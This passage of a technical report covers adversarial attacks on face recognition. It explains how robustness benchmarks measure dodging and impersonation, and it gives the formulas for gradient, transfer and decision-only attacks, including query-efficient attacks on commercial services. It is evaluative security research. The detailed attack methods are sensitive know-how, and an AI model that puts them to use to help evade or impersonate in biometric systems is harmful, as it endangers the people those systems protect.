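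Tong and colleagues add the objects to the photographs with software instead of printing them. This is much faster, but it leaves out the effects of printing, lighting and movement, which can weaken a physical attack. The success rates are therefore best read as an upper estimate for the same objects in the real world.

The IJCB organizers gave entrants examples of ten attack methods and used four in the private test. Two, PI-FGSM and SI-FGSM, use the gradients of a face recognition model. PI-FGSM places its changes in small patches, and SI-FGSM averages over copies of the image at several scales. Of the other two, one lays a grid of black lines over the face and the other changes the most significant bits of the pixel values. Neither uses a face recognition model, so they resemble ordinary occlusion and data corruption more than adversarial attacks.

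Tremoço and colleagues describe the four private attacks as unseen, but PI-FGSM is also on the public list, so only three were new to entrants. This matches a count of three given elsewhere in their paper. They applied all four methods to the 11,000 same-person pairs, making 44,000 dodging attacks, and used the two gradient methods for impersonation. They report 220,000 impersonation attacks, although two methods applied to 100,000 pairs would make 200,000. They do not explain the difference.

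### The attacker's knowledge

RobFR includes both white-box and transfer tests. Yang and colleagues used each of the 15 ordinary models as a substitute model to attack the other 14, which gives 210 combinations. To attack the two commercial services, from Microsoft and Tencent, they computed the adversarial images on four public models.

FACESEC adds two levels between no knowledge and full knowledge, in which the attacker knows only the training data or only the network architecture. This lets an evaluator see which of the two is more important to keep secret. The extra levels also add work, since each network now has 64 combinations of four kinds of alteration, four levels of knowledge, two goals, and either a separate perturbation for each photograph or one shared by several. That may be why Tong and colleagues tested only 100 people.

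The IJCB challenge organizers computed the gradient attacks on a single public ArcFace model, which served as a substitute for the entrants' networks. Yang and colleagues found that attacks transfer better between models with similar architectures. An entrant could therefore do well by submitting a network with a different architecture from the substitute's, even if the network was no harder to attack using a better-chosen substitute. Using several dissimilar substitutes would reduce this advantage.

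RobFR and FACESEC compute each attack against the same reference photograph that the system uses for comparison, which assumes that the attacker has that photograph. A real impersonator is more likely to have another picture of the target, perhaps from social media, whose embedding differs from that of the stored photograph. A benchmark could test this case with three photographs: one to alter, one of the target for computing the attack, and another of the target for the system to store.

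### Success rate, minimum perturbation and the curve between them

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the decision the attacker wanted within a given perturbation budget. Both RobFR and FACESEC calculate it as the share of wrong decisions under attack, which includes faces that the system already got wrong. This makes little difference for an ordinary model with 99.5% accuracy, but one of the defended models in RobFR is only 85.0% accurate on unaltered pairs, so its average "success rate" is 15% before any attack. An evaluator should either leave out the pairs that the model already gets wrong or report the error rate without an attack next to the success rate.

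A success rate at a single budget can also hide differences between models. White-box attacks on ordinary models typically need less than 2 levels, so at a budget of 8 nearly all the models may fail on nearly every pair. Yang and colleagues therefore search for the smallest change that works on each pair. They raise the budget until the attack succeeds, then halve the remaining range ten times to narrow it down. The median of these values over all pairs is the median minimum perturbation.

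Writing $\epsilon_i$ for the minimum perturbation of pair $i$, the success rate at any budget $\epsilon$ is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\epsilon)=\frac{\text{number of pairs with }\epsilon_i\le\epsilon}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

Plotting this against $\epsilon$ gives the success-against-budget curve, which crosses 50% at about the median. An example with two models and five pairs shows that the curve contains more information than the median.

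| Model | Minimum perturbation of the five pairs | Median | Success at 0.9 | Success at 2 | Success at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 2.5, 9.0 | 1.2 | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Q | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | 1.2 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The medians are equal, but Q is more robust against very small changes and P against larger ones.

The minimum perturbation measured for a model depends on the attack used to find it. For dodging on the public ArcFace model, the median l2 change, normalized for image size, is 1.09 levels with a one-step attack, 0.83 with an iterative one and 0.79 with the strongest attack in RobFR. The true minimum may be lower, so a large measured value can result from a robust model or a weak attack.

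Benchmarks that report accuracy need a different reading. OODFace expresses the damage as the relative loss of accuracy:

$$\mathrm{RCE}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Half of the LFW pairs show the same person, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. A model whose accuracy falls from 99.8% to 50% has a relative loss of only 49.9%, even though it now does no better than guessing. TALFW has the same baseline, and a strong attack there can push accuracy below 50%.

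The IJCB challenge ranks recognition models by a single robustness score:

$$(1-\mathrm{EER})\times(1-\mathrm{ASR})$$

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false match and false non-match rates are equal. The score combines EER with the attack success rate, which measures a different problem. A system with an EER of 1% and an attack success rate of 49% scores 0.50, and so does one with 29% on both. The first works well for honest users but is easy to attack, while the second fails honest users far too often for a bank or a border gate. Anyone choosing a system needs to see the two rates separately.

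### Sampling error

Even a well-designed benchmark gives only an estimate, because it tests a sample of faces. If an attack succeeds on a share $p$ of $n$ independent attempts, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A success rate of 50% on 100 photographs, the number used in FACESEC, has a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points. A rate of 20% on 500 photographs has a margin of about ±3.5 points, and a rate of 50% on the 3,000 LFW pairs that RobFR uses for one attack goal has a margin of about ±1.8 points. The formula for these margins is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For example, an attack that succeeds on all 100 photographs could have a true success rate of about 97%.

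Comparing two models combines the uncertainty in both results. If each is tested on a different set of 100 photographs and the attack success rates are near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about ±14 points. Testing both on the same photographs usually reduces this uncertainty, but the evaluator then has to compare the results photograph by photograph. Suppose an attack succeeds on 55 photographs against the first model and 45 against the second. If the 45 are all among the 55, the results differ on ten photographs, and in all ten the attack succeeds only against the first model, which is unlikely to be chance. If the results differ on 50 photographs, with the attack succeeding only against the first model on 30 and only against the second on 20, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

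The number of attempts can also overstate the sample size. For their transfer experiments, Zhong and Deng paired each of 100 source photographs with each of 100 target photographs, making 10,000 pairs. The formula gives a margin of about ±1 point for a success rate of 50%. But if some source faces are easier to disguise than others, the 100 attempts that start from the same face tend to succeed or fail together. If the source face alone determined the outcome, the effective sample size would be 100 and the margin would be ±10 points. An evaluator can allow for this by resampling people instead of pairs when computing the confidence interval.

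### Open and secret tests

Publishing a benchmark lets other researchers check and extend it. Yang and colleagues released the code of RobFR, and Kang and colleagues offer a toolkit that can apply their alterations to other datasets. But developers can tune a model to a public test until it does well on that test and no other. A private test avoids this, though outsiders cannot inspect its images or repeat the measurement.

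The IJCB organizers combined the two approaches by publishing training material and keeping the test set and its attack settings private. According to Biometric Update's *Youverse-run challenge shows biometrics vulnerable to certain low-tech attacks* (2025), Youverse, one of the organizers, released a full benchmark, a dataset and an attack toolkit when the competition closed. The release helps later research, but developers can now train against the grid and bit attacks, so a good score in 2026 is weaker evidence of robustness than the same score in the original competition.

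Secrecy also does not make the entries comparable. According to the challenge paper's abstract, all models were trained only on the data provided, but the winner of the recognition track used a network pretrained on CASIA-WebFace, a separate collection of faces. Some of the difference between entries may therefore come from training data.

### What an open-set identification benchmark would need

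RobFR, TALFW, OODFace and the recognition track of the IJCB challenge all test verification. FACESEC also tests a classifier that always chooses one of 100 people. None of the five tests open-set identification, and other recent work does not cover it either. The survey by Kilany and Mahfouz is limited to verification, and the two tracks of the 2026 IJCB competition *Adapting Foundation Models for Face Recognition* differ in the amount of training data, not in the attacks.

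*Damnatio Memoriae* (2026), a paper on making a model forget chosen people, contains a search protocol that would suit an attack benchmark. Its gallery holds the people of interest and 50,000 other people as distractors. The threshold is set using people who are not in the gallery. A search succeeds only if the right person ranks first and scores above the threshold.

Turning an identification benchmark into a robustness test would require altered photographs of enrolled people to test dodging, and photographs altered to match enrolled targets to test impersonation. The impersonation test should run both with and without the attackers in the gallery. Any gallery photograph of an attacker should differ from the one they alter.

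To set the threshold, the builder would also need many people who are not enrolled in the gallery. At a false positive identification rate of 1%, searches for 10,000 such people give about 100 false alarms, enough for a reasonably stable threshold. LFW has only 5,749 people, so it would give about 57 even if none of them were enrolled. A threshold taken from a verification test would be far too loose for a gallery of 50,000.

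Results should cover several gallery sizes. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) writes the false negative identification rate as $\mathrm{FNIR}(N,R,T)$, where $N$ is the number of enrolled people, $R$ the number of candidates examined and $T$ the threshold. Attack success depends on the same three quantities, so an evaluator could report it in the same notation.

The extra computation would be modest, because most of a benchmark's computation goes into generating the attacks, and the system needs only one embedding for each altered image, whatever the size of the gallery. Comparing 3,000 altered images with 50,000 gallery entries takes 150 million comparisons of short vectors, which a graphics processor can do in seconds. Adding a search test to a verification benchmark would therefore require little more than a gallery, a set of strangers and new thresholds.

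### Official tests and legal duties

NIST runs ongoing tests of both verification (one-to-one) and identification (one-to-many). Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes new entries in the one-to-one test, and the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced results from the one-to-many test in August 2026. These tests measure accuracy on very large collections, but Tremoço and colleagues note that NIST's programme does not explicitly address adversarial machine learning. A high rank is therefore not evidence that a product resists adversarial images.

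The closest official test concerns presentation attacks. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 images and videos of attacks and 21,000 of genuine faces. The algorithms had to detect attacks from the image or video alone. The test did not measure whether the attacks would have fooled a face recognition model, and it excluded digital injection.

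NIST treated impersonation and evasion, its word for dodging, as separate tasks. The evasion task included people wearing ordinary surgical and cloth masks, so a detector could succeed by detecting the mask. NIST kept all the images private and named only three of the nine attack types, the ones several developers detected well. Some of the unnamed types were much harder to detect. For one of them, the best algorithm in the evasion task missed 62% of attacks when set to reject 1% of genuine faces.

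Public robustness benchmarks for face recognition mostly test verification, while European law places the duty to resist adversarial images mainly on identification systems. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, as adopted in 2024, classes remote biometric identification as high-risk but excludes from that category systems whose sole purpose is to verify that people are who they claim to be. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and lists adversarial examples among the threats that providers must address where appropriate. It sets no success rate or perturbation budget. Under the 2024 text, these duties apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

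## How adversarial images are computed against face embeddings

Most attacks on face recognition began as attacks on image classifiers, in which the attacker changes the pixels to lower the score of the correct class or raise the score of another. A deployed face model gives no class scores, so the attacker tries to change the distance between two embeddings instead.

An attacker could still keep the classification layer used in training and target whichever training identity it assigns to the target's face. Zhong and Deng compared this with attacking the embedding directly. They computed impersonation attacks on each of four networks that differed only in their training data, then tested them on the other three. The attacks on labels succeeded in 11% of attempts on average, and the attacks on embeddings in 28%. Their explanation is that networks trained on different people have different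 classes but arrange faces in similar ways.

### The objective for dodging and impersonation

Let $f(x)$ be the embedding of image $x$, scaled to length 1, and let $r$ be the reference photograph with which the system compares it. The squared distance between the two embeddings is

$$D(x,r)=\|f(x)-f(r)\|_2^2$$

In a dodging attack, $r$ shows the same person as $x$, and the attacker looks for the altered image $x'$ that is farthest from it within the perturbation budget $\epsilon$:

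$$\max_{x'}\;D(x',r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_p\le\epsilon$$

Here $p$ is 2 or infinity, depending on the norm. In an impersonation attack, $r$ shows the target, and the attacker minimizes the same distance under the same limit:

$$\min_{x'}\;D(x',r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_p\le\epsilon$$

Neither formula contains the decision threshold. The attacker moves the embedding as far as the budget allows, and the evaluator then checks whether it moved far enough to change the decision. An evaluator can therefore score one set of images at several thresholds, or against a whole gallery, without recomputing the attack.

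Some papers use cosine similarity instead of the squared Euclidean distance $D$. For embeddings of length 1, the choice hardly matters because $D=2-2\cos$, so their gradients lie along the same line. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) reports similar effects from cosine and Euclidean objectives on six face models, including AdaFace, MagFace and CosFace.

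In dodging, if $r$ is the photograph that the attacker is altering, the distance starts at its minimum of zero, where the gradient is also zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. The attacker can solve this by making a small random change before the first step or by using a second photograph of the same person as $r$.

### One step, many steps and momentum

The gradient $\nabla_x D$ lists how fast the distance changes as each colour value changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses it once. For dodging under an l-infinity budget, the altered image is

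$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x D(x,r)\big)$$

and for impersonation the plus becomes a minus. If three entries of the gradient are 0.03, −0.002 and 0.0001 and the budget is 8 levels, the changes are +8, −8 and +8. The attacker uses the full budget even where the effect is tiny, because the l-infinity norm counts only the largest change. A 112-by-112 colour crop has 37,632 values, and their small effects add up. Under an l2 budget, the attacker instead scales the whole gradient to length $\epsilon$, so the values with the most effect change most.

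A single step relies on the gradient staying the same all the way to the edge of the budget, which it rarely does. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a new gradient before each:

$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_t}D(x_t,r)\big)\Big)$$

If a pixel value has changed by more than the budget, clipping moves it back to the nearest allowed value. With a budget of 8, a value that started at 120 and has reached 128.4 goes back to 128. Yang and colleagues took 20 steps of $1.5\epsilon/20$ in their white-box tests, or 0.6 levels per step for a budget of 8. The steps add up to 12 levels, so a value could reach the limit and then move partway back if the gradient changed sign.

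For dodging on a ResNet50 model, one-step FGSM needed a median change of 2.64 levels, compared with 1.59 for 20-step BIM. FGSM is still useful for quickly checking that the gradients work, but BIM is a sensible standard for white-box tests under an l-infinity budget.

The momentum iterative method (MIM) adds up the gradients from successive steps instead of following only the latest:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\,g_t+\frac{\nabla_{x_t}D(x_t,r)}{\|\nabla_{x_t}D(x_t,r)\|_1}\qquad\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

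The division puts all gradients on the same scale, and the usual setting of $\mu=1$ gives every past gradient equal weight. Momentum steadies the direction, so the attack depends less on small irregularities of one network. This makes MIM useful for transfer tests, where the images are tried on other networks, but it doesn't help against the network used to compute them. On all 15 of RobFR's ordinary models, BIM needed a smaller median change than MIM for both goals.

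These methods also produce fractional changes. With BIM, the median change for impersonation on ShuffleNetV1 is 0.77 levels, but an ordinary image file stores only whole levels. An evaluator studying uploaded files should therefore round and save each image before scoring it.

### The smallest change that crosses the threshold

The methods so far use a fixed budget, so finding the smallest successful change means repeating them at different budgets. Carlini and Wagner's method (C&W) searches for that change directly. The original version uses class scores, so Yang and colleagues rewrote it with the decision threshold inside the objective. If $\tau$ is the distance beyond which the system rejects a pair, the dodging attack solves

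$$\min_{x'}\;\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\,\max\big(\tau-D(x',r),\,0\big)$$

The first term penalizes the size of the change and the second penalizes failure. With a threshold of 1.432, an image at distance 1.0 from $r$ is 0.432 short, and minimizing the second term increases its distance. Once the distance passes 1.432, the second term is zero and the optimization only shrinks the change. The constant $c$, chosen by binary search, balances the two terms. For impersonation, the second term becomes $\max(D(x',r)-\tau,0)$.

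Under the l2 norm, C&W found a smaller median change than BIM on all 15 ordinary models and for both goals. It is useful for worst-case estimates of how little an attacker must change, but it is slow and works poorly with l-infinity budgets. Its images also end up barely past the threshold, so a slightly different threshold or mild compression could reverse the decision. An attack that uses its full budget is therefore a better choice for transfer tests.

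### Why attacks transfer poorly between face models

A transfer attack uses a substitute model to make the adversarial image. Under the strict definition in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the attacker sends no queries to the target while making the image.

Whether a perturbation transfers depends on what the two models have in common. Yang and colleagues compared attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. Ordinary image classifiers tend to rely on similar regions of an image, but the face models relied on different parts of the same face. A perturbation concentrated on the regions one model relies on may therefore barely affect another. Li and Shao (2025), in *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples*, saw the same difference in the intermediate layers of several networks. Both observations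 come from inspecting example images, so they make the explanation plausible but don't show how much of the transfer gap it accounts for.

Landmark-guided cutout (LGC) is RobFR's response. Before each step, the software picks four facial landmarks at random, such as points around the eyes and nose, and blanks out a 7-by-7-pixel square around each. It then computes the gradient on the masked image:

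$$g_{t+1}=\mu\,g_t+\frac{\nabla_{x_t}D(M_t\odot x_t,\,r)}{\|\nabla_{x_t}D(M_t\odot x_t,\,r)\|_1}$$

The mask $M_t$ is 0 inside the squares and 1 elsewhere, and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication of the mask and the image. Hiding part of an important region makes the gradient depend more on the rest of the face. The squares move at every step and do not appear in the finished image.

LGC transferred better than FGSM, BIM and MIM in RobFR, but the gain was small when Li and Shao tested it again. Over the 12 pairings of FaceNet, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace, it raised MIM's average success by 1.7 percentage points for dodging and 1.3 for impersonation. Random resizing and padding, which uses no knowledge of faces, raised it by 4.5 and 3.9 points. Li and Shao argue that a network's attention on a face with missing parts poorly predicts its attention on a whole one. Their own method maps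 which features matter at each step of a momentum attack, adds the maps together, and then attacks all the features in the combined map. It raised MIM's success by 5.7 and 4.8 points.

Other methods vary the input or the substitute model more strongly. The averages below are calculated from Zhong and Deng's results for the 12 pairings of their four networks. Every attack has a budget of 10 levels, and success means impersonation at a false match rate of 0.1%.

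| Attack | Average transfer success |
|---|---|
| One step, training labels | 5.5% |
| Several steps, training labels | 11.2% |
| One step, embeddings | 13.1% |
| Several steps, embeddings | 27.8% |
| Several steps, embeddings, momentum | 39.1% |
| The same with random shifts, rotations and scaling | 78.7% |
| The same with dropout as well | 88.3% |

Dropout switches off random units in the substitute model's convolutional layers at each step, so one network behaves like a series of slightly different ones. Random shifts, rotations and scaling stop the perturbation from depending on exact pixel positions.

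*Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input* (Byun, Cho and colleagues, 2022) extends image variation by rendering the face at each step as if it were printed on a pillow, from a random angle and in random light, and computing the gradient through the rendering. With ArcFace as the substitute model and three other models as targets, the average impersonation success rate was 73%, compared with 61% for random resizing.

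### Attacks that see only the decision

A system that answers only "match" or "no match" gives the attacker no gradient. A small change to the image usually leaves the answer the same, so most queries reveal nothing about which direction to take. The evolutionary attack by Dong and colleagues avoids this by starting from an image that already succeeds. For dodging, that can be random noise. For impersonation, it is a photograph of the target. The attack then moves this image towards the attacker's own photograph while keeping the decision unchanged:

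$$\min_{x'}\;\|x'-x\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x'\text{ still producing the wanted decision}$$

At each step, the algorithm makes a random change to the image and queries the system. It keeps the new image only if the decision still holds and the image is closer to the original. An impersonation attack therefore begins with a picture of the target and ends with one that looks like the attacker but still matches the target.

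Purely random steps almost never bring the image closer to the original. In a space of 37,632 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the line back to the original, so a step of length $s$ from distance $L$ gives a new distance of about $\sqrt{L^2+s^2}$, which is greater than $L$. Dong and colleagues prove that the chance of an improvement falls at least as fast as one over the square of the number of dimensions. They therefore bias every step towards the original and adjust the strength of the bias so that about one step in five succeeds.

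The algorithm saves further queries by searching on a 45-by-45 grid and enlarging the result to full size. It changes only a twentieth of the grid's values at a time and favours those where earlier changes helped. About 2,000 queries were enough to produce a change that people could not see.

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025), which concerns image classifiers in general, combines decision-only queries with gradients from substitute models to choose better search directions. Decision-only attacks can test a complete product, including its face detection and resizing. They can also check white-box results, because a white-box attack was weak if a decision-only attack finds a smaller change on the same model.

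### Generating a new face from one batch of scores

Thousands of similar queries are easy for a service to notice or block. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) need only one batch of 100 face images per target, all chosen before the service returns any results. Their attack requires numerical similarity scores. Unlike the attacks above, it produces a new synthetic face that matches the target but visibly differs in an attribute such as gender. No perturbation budget applies because there is no original photograph to stay close to.

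Each score indicates how far the target's embedding points in the direction of one known face. Together, the scores locate the part of the embedding that lies in the space spanned by those faces. For a random embedding of $m$ numbers and a space of $k$ dimensions, the cosine between the embedding and its projection onto that space satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2]=\frac{k}{m}$$

With 100 faces and embeddings of 512 numbers, the typical cosine between the estimated and true embeddings is about 0.44, well above the public ArcFace threshold of 0.284, although the scores leave about 80% of the true embedding's squared length unknown. A second model, trained to turn embeddings back into pictures, then produces the face. The 100 faces come from directions typical of people who share an attribute, and combinations of them tend to keep that attribute.

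Kim and colleagues generated male faces to target women from the FairFace dataset and submitted them to Amazon's face comparison service. At the default threshold of 0.8, 93.9% of attempts produced a face that matched the target and that the attribute classifier labeled male. At 0.99, the setting Amazon recommends for police use, 13.7% did. The count of 100 excludes up to 10,000 preparatory comparisons, in which the attacker has the service compare the fixed faces with one another. The attacker can reuse these results for every target.

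The drop at 0.99 follows from the geometry, since a match at cosine threshold $\theta$ needs roughly $k\ge m\theta^2$ faces. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, examined why an earlier 100-query attack failed at strict thresholds. Against an open model with a threshold of about 0.52, set for one false match in a million, its reconstructed faces averaged a cosine of only 0.33 with their targets. The researchers then removed the sources of error one at a time:

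| Remaining errors | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| All | 0.33 |
| Without the mismatch between the two models' embeddings | 0.46 |
| Also with perfect reconstruction of the face | 0.53 |
| Also with the best choice of 100 directions | 0.64 |

Reducing all three errors raised success at Amazon's setting of 99 from 0.3% to 92.8% on LFW, still with 100 queries per target. On three open models set to allow one false match in a million, success ranged from 33% to 89%. The images were submitted digitally, and the generated faces did not look like the targets, so a human reviewer could notice the difference.

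Both attacks work because different well-trained face models place the same people at similar distances from one another, even when the models rely on different parts of the face. When Kim and colleagues attacked a model trained to a stricter threshold, whose embedding geometry differed more from the substitute's, the success rate fell to 0.13%. Hiding the scores would also block the direct attack, but not a decision-only attack or a company insider with access to the raw output.

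### Signs of a weak attack

Zhong and Deng's strongest attack succeeded in 88.3% of attempts against their four networks, but a one-step attack with training labels succeeded in only 5.5%. The one-step result alone would make the networks look almost immune, so an evaluator who reports a low success rate has to show that the attack was strong.

A simple test for too few steps is to double the number and see whether the success rate still rises. Byun and colleagues, who ran 300 steps on every image, note that earlier work on targeted attacks against classifiers often stopped too early. The number needed depends on the attack, so a figure copied from another paper may not be enough.

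Training labels are the wrong objective for attacking most face models, and a poor choice of objective can also make a defence look effective. When Yang and colleagues compressed images as JPEGs before recognition, the median l2 change needed for dodging was 1.36 levels with BIM, well above the 0.58 to 0.91 they measured for undefended models. With C&W it was 0.75, within the undefended range of 0.54 to 0.85. Part of the difference may come from their running C&W for 100 steps and BIM for 20.

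The result of a transfer test can depend heavily on the choice of substitute model. With the plain iterative embedding attack, Zhong and Deng's images succeeded in 8% of attempts on average when they were computed on a network trained on CASIA-WebFace, and in 51% when the network was trained on VGGFace2. Averaging the objective over several dissimilar substitutes reduces this dependence. *Adv-TGD* (2026) follows a common recent practice, optimizing on three face models and testing on a fourth, unused one. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows for image classifiers that a favourable substitute alone can produce high transfer rates, so attack methods need to be compared using the same substitutes.

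An attack can also fail because it ignores the steps before recognition. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) computed dodging attacks on an ArcFace model and tested them on the same model, changing only the face detector that cropped the image. Success fell by up to 78%, while the method used to shrink the image made little difference. Computing the attack over several detectors and resizing methods at once recovered up to 27%. Resistance to an attack made for another detector's crops therefore does not show that the recognition model is robust.

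Some results suggest a faulty attack, whatever the model. A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one on the same network, and a transfer attack should not beat a white-box attack with the same budget. The success rate should also reach 100% as the budget grows. With an l-infinity budget of 255 levels, an impersonator can replace the whole image with the reference photograph, so an attack that still fails at that budget has a fault in its code or optimization.

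## Verification and identification compared under the same attack

Few researchers have run the same attack against both tasks, and those who have mostly used recognition networks from the second half of the 2010s, so the success rates they report do not predict how a current product would perform. The differences between the tasks should remain valid for longer, because they follow from how decisions are made in each task. But researchers often change the photographs, the threshold or the training along with the task, and any of these changes can produce a difference of the same size.

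### The smallest change that works in each task

Dong and colleagues tested their decision-only attack against three models on both tasks. For verification, they used 500 same-person pairs from LFW for dodging and 500 different-person pairs for impersonation. For closed-set identification, they put one photograph of each of 500 people in a gallery, altered a second photograph of each person, and chose impersonation targets at random. All three models recognized every selected image correctly before the attack.

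The table shows the average squared change per colour value after 100,000 queries, in millionths, with colour values on a 0-to-1 scale.

| Model | Goal | Verification | Identification | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | Impersonation | 12 | 23 | 1.9 |
| CosFace | Impersonation | 5.3 | 15 | 2.8 |
| ArcFace | Impersonation | 12 | 26 | 2.2 |
| SphereFace | Dodging | 13 | 9.9 | 0.8 |
| CosFace | Dodging | 11 | 7.5 | 0.7 |
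| ArcFace | Dodging | 16 | 16 | 1.0 |

Impersonation required two to three times as much squared change to the image in identification as in verification, while dodging required the same amount or less. All these changes are invisible. Squaring makes the gap look larger than it is. For impersonation against CosFace, the typical change to a colour value rose from about 0.6 to 1.0 levels out of 255, a factor of 1.7.

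The success conditions explain the pattern. Closed-set search is harder than verification for an impersonator, whose own entry initially scores far higher than the target's. It can be easier for a dodger, because the attack succeeds if any of the 499 other people's entries scores higher than the attacker's own.

A small calculation shows how large these effects can be. Suppose the attacker's unaltered photograph scores 0.65 against their stored photograph, 0.15 against the nearest other person and 0 against the target, and that the stored embeddings are at right angles to one another. The shortest turn of the embedding that lets entry $j$ draw level with the attacker's own entry is

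$$\varphi=\arcsin\left(\frac{s_a-s_j}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

With a verification threshold of 0.30, the four attacks need these turns:

| Goal | Verification | Closed-set identification |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 17.5° | 27.4° |
| Dodging | 23.1° | 20.7° |

If the pixel change grows in proportion to the turn, the squared distortion for identification is 2.5 times that for verification in impersonation and 0.8 times in dodging. Both ratios fall within the measured ranges. The scores are only illustrative, so this agreement supports the explanation but does not prove it.

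In this calculation, the threshold affects only the verification column, but it can reverse the comparison with identification. Dodging becomes easier in verification than in identification above a threshold of about 0.34, and impersonation becomes harder above about 0.46. The ratios that Dong and colleagues measured therefore apply to their thresholds and their gallery of 500, and a bank with a strict threshold could see the opposite.

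The two tasks also used different sets of photographs, so some of the difference may come from the faces. A partial check on a second dataset, MegaFace, again found impersonation harder in identification, by factors of 1.6 to 2.2. The dodging result did not clearly repeat, with ratios of 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2. The evidence that identification makes impersonation harder is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes dodging easier.

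### Why pair accuracy stops near 50%

Hussain, Huster and colleagues (2022), in *ReFace*, trained a network to produce a dodging perturbation in a single pass, with changes of up to about 8 levels out of 255. They tested the attack on photographs from VGGFace2. The verification test used 917,692 pairs, and in half of them both photographs showed the same person. For identification, they drew 1,000 random galleries of 100 people and altered only the probes.

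The table shows their results for one target, an Inception network trained with the SphereFace loss. In the transfer test, they trained the generator against a ResNet instead. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random same-person pair scores higher than a random different-person pair.

| Measure | No attack | Transfer attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification AUC | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
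| Accuracy on balanced pairs | 94.4% | 67.9% | 48.4% |
| Rank-1 accuracy | 78.5% | 43.5% | 0.0% |

An accuracy of 48.4% looks as if the attack failed half the time, but it failed almost never. When half the pairs show the same person, accuracy is

$$\text{Accuracy}=\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{FNMR})+\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{FMR})$$

Dodging attacks can only cause errors on same-person pairs, which make up half of the test. If the system rejects all of these pairs and still accepts 5% of different-person pairs, its accuracy is 47.5%. In all six white-box tests, accuracy ended between 48.0% and 49.4%.

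Rank-1 accuracy has no such floor, because every search has a correct match that the attack can move out of first place. It can even fall below the 1% expected from random guessing in a gallery of 100. The generator learns to move each embedding as far as possible from its original position, which tends to put the right person at the bottom of the ranking.

The transfer column has a different explanation. An AUC of 0.87 means that a same-person pair usually beats one stranger, but rank-1 accuracy requires the right entry to beat 99 strangers at once. Suppose the 43.5% of probes that still rank the right person first beat nearly every stranger. The other 56.5% then need to beat only 77% of strangers on average to bring the AUC to 0.87:

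$$\frac{0.87-0.435}{0.565}=0.77$$

For those probes, about 23 of the 99 strangers rank above the right person. The AUC can therefore still look reasonably good when the search fails more than half the time.

The 67.9% pair accuracy in the same column should be treated with caution. A generator trained against another ResNet produced almost the same AUC (0.88) and rank-1 accuracy (43.1%) on this target, but a pair accuracy of 82.3%. The 14-point gap might be due to the fixed threshold or a misprint.

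Hussain and colleagues also tested commercial services from Amazon and Microsoft, using 500 same-person and 500 different-person pairs at a similarity threshold of 0.5. They searched a gallery of 500 people on Amazon's service only.

| Measure | Amazon, clean | Amazon, attacked | Microsoft, clean | Microsoft, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-person recall | 91.0% | 30.2% | 83.0% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy on balanced pairs | 95.5% | 64.7% | 91.0% | 50.1% |
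| Rank-1 accuracy | 82.0% | 16.4% | not tested | not tested |

Microsoft's recall and accuracy figures together imply that the service rejected about 98% of pairs, whether they showed the same person or different people. Its 50.1% accuracy is about what random guessing would achieve, but random guessing would accept half of all impostors. The service would have been useless for verifying genuine users, though still fairly secure against impostors.

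For Amazon, rank-1 accuracy is best compared with recall, because both cover only people the system should recognize. Rank-1 accuracy fell by 66 points and recall by 61. Pair accuracy fell by only 31 points, so using it instead would make identification look far more fragile than verification. Relative to the starting values, the attack removed about two thirds of the correct matches in verification and four fifths in identification. The size of the gallery affects this remaining gap. With more people in the gallery, rank-1 accuracy would probably fall further, while recall would stay the same.

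### How the threshold can reverse the comparison

Later studies of privacy tools come closer to a controlled comparison. These tools alter a person's photographs before they go online so that a stranger's software can't recognize the person, which this report calls dodging.

In *3D-Aware Adversarial Makeup Generation for Facial Privacy Protection*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) compared eight methods on both verification and identification. They altered photographs from LFW and CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution celebrity pictures, and drew the search probes from the images altered for verification. They tested verification at false match rates of 1% and 0.1%. Each search covered the full dataset, which is 30,000 images for CelebA-HQ. The table gives the share of CelebA-HQ images that FaceNet failed to recognize. TIP-IM adds faint noise, while AMT-GAN and the researchers' own 3DAM-GAN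 add makeup.

| Alteration | Verification, FMR 1% | Rank-1 search | Verification, FMR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
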